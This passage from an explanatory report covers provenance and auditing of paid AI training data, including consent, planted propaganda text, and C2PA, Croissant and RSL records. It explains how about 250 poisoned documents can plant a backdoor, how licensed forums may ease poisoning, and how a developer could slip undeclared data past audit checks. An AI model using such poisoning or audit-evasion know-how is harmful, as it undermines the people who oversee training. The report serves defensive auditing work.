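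The app also apparently didn't tell the other person on an ordinary call about the recording. This can be legal, because US federal law generally requires only one participant's consent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's analysis of a lawsuit over a different recording tool. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, and California's law allows $5,000 per violation, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining all-party consent*. The seller of a dataset could therefore truthfully state that it had obtained legal consent, even if half the people speaking in the dataset had never heard of the seller. A useful provenance record would have to list whose consent the seller obtained.

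Aiello (2026) reports in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* that by March 2026 Neon was offering recordings of calls between "consenting parties". If Neon checks that both people agreed, this solves the consent problem but doesn't prevent fake conversations, because two consenting friends can still read a chatbot's script to each other for the money.

### Planted text on the open web

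People also plant text for AI systems to absorb when no developer is paying for it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of sites whose Kremlin-linked articles DFRLab found in Common Crawl. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. Few people visit the sites, which suggests that the articles are intended in large part for search engines and AI systems. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

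A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a much smaller effect. Only 5% of the chatbots' answers repeated Kremlin disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly when few better sources covered the question. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Several of these chatbots also search the web before answering, so neither result shows how much the articles influenced training.

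A licence could make a platform such as Reddit a more attractive target for planted text. Marketers and propagandists can see from the licence that AI developers value the site, and posts from a paid source may be filtered less strictly than random web pages. If one in ten planted posts on a licensed forum got past both the moderators and the developer's filters, getting 250 into the training data would take 2,500 attempts. Graf and colleagues' results imply roughly 190,000 attempts for randomly chosen web pages.

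The one-in-ten figure is invented, but machine-written posts can stay up on Reddit. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on one of its forums over several months, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them in 2025. Google and OpenAI both had licences for Reddit's data at the time.

Still, much of the reward for planting text on Reddit doesn't depend on a licence. Developers copied the site before they paid for it, and a fake product recommendation can also influence ordinary readers and search results. A licence offers some protection, because developers who receive deletion notices can remove planted posts from their data when moderators catch them later. Licensing probably increases the reward somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Comparing promotional spam on Reddit and on similar unlicensed forums before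 and after the 2024 deals would help estimate the increase, although chatbots were making spam easier to produce everywhere during the same period.

### What news coverage misses

In the Stack Overflow and Spirit cases, the money went to a company that controlled an archive, while the people who wrote it had no say in the sale. Adobe and Neon paid contributors, but the pictures or conversations those contributors sold depended on other people who got nothing. In the streaming fraud case, by contrast, Smith controlled both the songs and the listeners, and exploited a rule under which activity earned money without any check that it was real. Sharing the money more widely could therefore reduce resentment and improve consent, but it would do little to stop fraud like his.

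Journalists learned about these cases because each one left a public trace, such as a comment on Discord, a defaced web page, an indictment or a bankruptcy filing. A publisher that quietly pads its archive with chatbot articles leaves no such trace, so journalists probably miss frauds like this.

News coverage also makes paid data look worse than they are, because journalists rarely report on licensed archives that work as promised. Rob Kelly has logged 99 licensing deals, and most have never drawn a public complaint about faked or poisoned data. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the absence of reports can't show whether serious faults are rare or fairly common. Suppose that 10% of 99 archives had a serious fault and that journalists would discover one fault in twenty. There would still be a 61% chance of no reports. If only 1% were faulty, the chance would be 95%. Developers could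 provide better evidence by publishing how many items they rejected from each type of seller, and why, without naming anyone.

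## Provenance standards and technical checks

Buyers seldom get a record of who or what wrote each article in a publisher's archive, so a publisher can pad the archive with chatbot articles without buyers noticing. Industry groups have designed standard formats for such records, and researchers have built methods for checking which data a developer trained on.

To show what a model learned from, records must connect each item to its creator, the finished dataset to a particular training run, and that run to the model people use. If one of these connections is missing, someone can substitute different data or a different model without contradicting the rest of the records.

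### From the creator to the dataset

Four standards cover different parts of this step.

| Standard | What it records | Who vouches for the record | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance provenance standards | A dataset's source, history, legal rights and intended use | The organisation that issues the dataset | 1.0.0, with a draft successor from May 2026 |
| C2PA content credentials | How a camera or program made or edited a file | Whoever controls the signing key, such as a camera maker | 2.3, January 2026 |
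| Croissant | A dataset's files, sources, processing steps and conditions of use | The dataset's publisher, usually without a signature | 1.1, February 2026 |
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | What AI developers may do with a website's content, and for what payment | The website's owner, with independent proof optional | 1.0, December 2025 |

The Data & Trust Alliance is a non-profit consortium of large companies. Its standards describe whole datasets. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the date and type of the data among the details they cover. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports, without giving a figure, that the company approved new datasets faster when it tested the standards. IBM changed other tools and procedures at the same time.

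The test also showed that the standards' question about whether data were anonymised was badly designed. The answer depends on legal definitions, so IBM recommended asking which privacy tool the supplier had used. A yes-or-no question about AI use would be ambiguous in the same way. OASIS, a standards organisation, is developing the standards' successor. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until June 12 to respond to the draft.

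Croissant is a format for describing datasets from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium. Version 1.1 can link a single record to its source and name the person or program responsible for each processing step. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions. Sites such as Hugging Face embed these descriptions in the datasets they host, so the count doesn't show how many include a full history. Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1, but a record of when a crawler copied a page doesn't identify the page's author.

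C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, works with individual files. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record, called a manifest, which contains a digital fingerprint of the file. If anyone changes the file without updating the manifest, the fingerprints no longer match. In *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, Wondrasek (2026) reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone supports the system and that Sony, LinkedIn and TikTok are signing content. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a programme that tests products for creating and reading manifests. The programme also covers the companies that issue signing certificates. It tests whether a product follows the standard, so a certified product can still sign a false caption.

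The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) lets a website's owner set separate terms for training and retrieval, and charge per crawl or each time a developer trains on the content. The owner can affirm the right to license the content by setting a field to "true", and linking to independent evidence of that right is optional. The terms can change, and developers normally have 30 days before they must check them again. A developer that wants to prove it had permission should therefore keep a dated copy of the terms with the data.

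*RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025) reports that more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL by December 2025, but endorsements don't show how many developers follow its terms. RSL lets publishers demand usage reports, but other groups have to define what the reports contain. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one format for such reports, which tracks how AI systems retrieve, cite and present articles. This format would help a publisher bill for retrieval but wouldn't show which articles a model was trained on.

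### A photograph with valid signatures and a false history

A photographer uses a camera that supports C2PA to take a picture of fishing boats. The camera signs a record of the time and the device. She crops the picture in an editing program, which signs a record of the crop and links it to the camera's record. She uploads the cropped picture to a stock library with the caption "Genoa harbour". The library sells it with 100,000 other images to a data vendor, which describes the collection in Croissant and sells the collection to an AI developer.

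Every signature in this chain could be valid even if the picture is fake. The photographer may have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated harbour, and the camera would still have correctly recorded that it took a photograph. Her caption could also be wrong about the location, since the boats may have been in Naples. If the editing program includes the caption in the signed record, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the caption since.

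The person who signs a picture may also not own it. A thief could take an unsigned copy from a website, open it in an approved program and sign it under another name. The real photographer's earlier record would help settle the dispute, but only if she still had it. The vendor could also add a false statement about the whole collection, such as "all pictures taken by people", by repeating what the library told it.

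C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the signer's identity, so a developer that finds a false caption can question the signer. But the record may not reach the developer, since Jia and colleagues write that aggregators often remove information about contributors when they sell data. A missing credential is also weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most older pictures never had one.

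### From the dataset to the training run

The fingerprints in these records are hashes, which are fixed-length numbers that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular hash.

A seller can sign a manifest for an archive that lists the hash of every article it delivers. The developer can combine a million of these hashes in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one number remains. If the developer publishes that number before training, it can later prove that a particular article was in the archive by revealing about 20 other hashes (2²⁰ is just over a million), without showing anyone the other articles.

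A hash matches only an exact copy. Developers remove page layouts, correct odd characters and cut documents into pieces, so they need to log each change to trace the processed text back to the files the seller delivered. The manifest also shows only what the seller delivered, and the developer may have trained on something else.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer might prove which data it used to train a model. The developer gives a trusted auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training code, and copies of the weights saved during training. Rerunning all of the training would cost too much, and tiny differences between computers would still change the final weights slightly, so the auditor reruns a few sections and checks that the new weights are close to the saved ones.

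The researchers also found a cheaper test that the auditor can apply to every section. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. They measure it as

*memorisation* = *average error on unseen texts* − *error on this text*.

Memorisation of a text should jump in the first copy of the weights saved after the model trained on it. An auditor can use the size of these jumps to check whether the developer skipped some of the data. The auditor first finds the jump size that 10% of unseen texts fall below. Skipped texts behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If 3% of all the supposedly used texts fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 30% of them, because 10% of 30% is 3%.

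After training, a dishonest developer might search for a false training history that leads to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Their checks add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training. They tested the checks on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to one billion weights.

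They acknowledge that an efficient test will almost certainly miss a false history that differs from the true one in only a few items. That is a serious limit when 250 documents can create a simple backdoor. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add that the memorisation test is poor at detecting extra data. If a developer trains on undeclared data as well as everything it declared, the declared texts will still show the expected jumps.

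Liu and Sharma's method writes a signed log during training. Each time the weights change, the log records a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights before and after. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can later remove an entry without detection. The method then reruns a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. For a model with two billion weights on two processors, this increased training time and memory use by up to 19% and 11%, respectively.

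Randomly checking 1% of updates is usually enough to catch a developer that spreads undeclared text across many of them. If *k* updates contain undeclared text, the chance that the checks miss all of them is 0.99ᵏ. The checks have about a 92% chance of catching a developer that puts one undeclared document in each of 250 updates, but only about a 10% chance if it packs all 250 documents into ten updates. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared text evenly in their tests, so their near-perfect detection rates may not apply to a developer that concentrates it.

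The log is also only as reliable as the program that signs it, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume the developer can't copy or change how it works.

Secure hardware could replace that assumption. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can use it to sign a hash of the program they are running. If that program also records hashes of its data, an auditor can check what it processed without trusting the developer's staff. The auditor must instead trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against physical tampering. A frontier training run would also need to connect signed records from thousands of processors. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Liu and Sharma tested this approach, so their costs are a poor guide to its cost.

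Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, require less trust. Allen and colleagues describe a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and can later answer an auditor's questions about them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines provenance records, which show which datasets the developer was allowed to use, with zero-knowledge proofs of which parts it used.

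The main obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 100 billion weights would need nearly three hours per update, and training can take many thousands of updates. Better methods or more computers would reduce the time, but Liu and Sharma judge existing methods usually too slow to be practical.

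### From the training run to the released model

Even a perfect log of a training run doesn't show that customers are using the resulting model. The developer might train the model further or put a different one on its servers. If the weights are public, anyone can check by comparing their hash with the last entry in the log, but customers of a closed model can't.

*ZKPROV* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to show that an answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset, without revealing the model or the data. Secure hardware could also sign a statement of which weights produced an answer. Both methods need the developer's cooperation.

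Other tests look for traces of training in the model's behaviour. Language models tend to remember texts from late in training better than earlier ones, so what a model remembers partly reveals the order of its training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues used this to check whether more than 40 fine-tuned models came from known training runs. The original models had one to twelve billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance that an unrelated model would match the order so closely was at most about one in 100 million. An auditor who has the training log could use this test, but it wouldn't reveal what a developer added to the model afterwards.

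Outsiders usually have to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text at all, which is harder. Tests for this are called membership inference. The simplest measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict their training texts better than others. But a model may also predict an unseen text well because the text is simple or quotes a familiar source. Memorisation also fades, and outsiders don't have copies of the weights from just after the model was trained on the text.

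Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several such tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* Most did barely better than guessing. Even a much better test would produce many false accusations if the developer had used few of the texts. For example, a test might flag 20% of the texts a model was trained on and only 1% of the others. If a developer had used 100 of a publisher's 10,000 articles, that test would flag about 20 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about five in six accusations would be wrong.

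Combining results from many articles can give stronger evidence about whether a developer used a publisher's archive. A weak test might flag 50% of unused articles and 55% of used ones. If it flagged 550 of the publisher's 1,000 articles, the probability of at least that many flags would be about one in 1,000 if the developer had used none of them. To calculate this, the publisher would need to know that the test flags half of comparable unused articles. Articles written after the model's release are certainly unused, but they mention new people and events, which also makes them harder for the model to predict.

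Planted markers let a publisher test whether a developer trained on its archive, with an exactly known risk of a false accusation. The publisher generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random, hides copies of it in the archive and keeps the others secret. If the developer never used the archive, the planted sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best.

Making the model remember the marker is harder. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid made-up sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. Their test could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. With longer sequences and many more repetitions, it scored a planted sequence higher than an unplanted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers routinely remove repeated text and gibberish,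 which would remove many markers. Some also hide the probabilities that these tests need.

A successful marker test doesn't show where the developer got the text, because a pirate site may have copied the archive with the marker in it. The developer may also have used the archive even if the test fails. Membership tests can justify a closer look at a developer's records, but they can't replace them.

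### What a purchase adds

A buyer can make these records a condition of the sale. The contract could require a signed manifest, ban the removal of C2PA credentials, and withhold part of the payment until the seller supplies the manifest and credentials. A developer who scrapes a page has no such leverage over its owner. The seller could also require the developer to keep a training log. The few published contracts, such as Defined.ai's standard terms, require much less, but the technology would allow stronger terms.

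A purchase also creates business records that an auditor can compare with the technical ones. If a magazine's manifest lists 1,000,000 articles and the training log contains 940,000 of them, the developer should be able to explain what happened to the rest. If the log also includes 200,000 articles attributed to the magazine that aren't in the manifest, someone has probably mislabelled scraped or machine-written text. A $5 million payment to a vendor whose data don't appear in the log may point to an undeclared dataset.

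These comparisons are useful because the seller keeps its own copy of the invoice and manifest, so a developer that falsifies its records alone risks being caught. They are much weaker if the seller helps with the falsification. An invoice also shows only what the developer bought, which may differ from what it used, and doesn't cover data it copied for free.

Record keeping doesn't prevent a contributor from submitting poisoned articles. If a contributor slips 250 of them into the magazine, the seller will list them in its manifest, the developer will train on them, and every hash and signature will be correct. Liu and Sharma say their method catches data changes on the scale of known poisoning attacks, but they mean data that the trainer secretly added, removed or replaced. In their log, a poisoned article from the declared dataset would look like any other article.

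The records become more useful once somebody finds a poisoned article. If the manifest links articles to contributors, investigators can use it with the training log to find out which of that contributor's other articles the developer used, and in which models.

### Costs, anonymity and small sellers

Good records cost money, and small contributors can least afford them. A $500 bill for preparing a dataset's records would be 0.05% of the price of a $1 million archive, but more than the price of a $400 collection. Jia and colleagues note that existing tools for tracking data require people to enter information by hand. They suggest building automatic logging into software that developers already use, such as PyTorch. A collecting society or data union could also prepare records for all its members. A buyer that wants unusually detailed records could pay for them separately.

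Detailed records can also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech. The C2PA specifications let creators remove some sensitive details and choose whether to use the system at all, but companies that build it into their products might override these protections. Even without a name, the time and place of a photograph can identify whoever took it.

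A stock library could give buyers a code instead of the photographer's name, and a data union could do the same for its members. The code protects the photographer only as long as the library keeps its records secure and resists demands to hand them over.

Strict requirements could also favour large sellers, which already have lawyers and technical staff. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* reports that the variety of dataset licences is a particular burden for startups. If developers accept only files with full credentials, they will exclude honest photographers with older cameras, while a large library can meet the standard even if its contributors' captions are unreliable. Buyers could reduce this advantage by accepting a short standard form for small sales and checking a sample of the work directly. They could require the most demanding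 records only from sellers that supply enough items to cause serious damage, as long as they also check that several small sellers aren't the same person.
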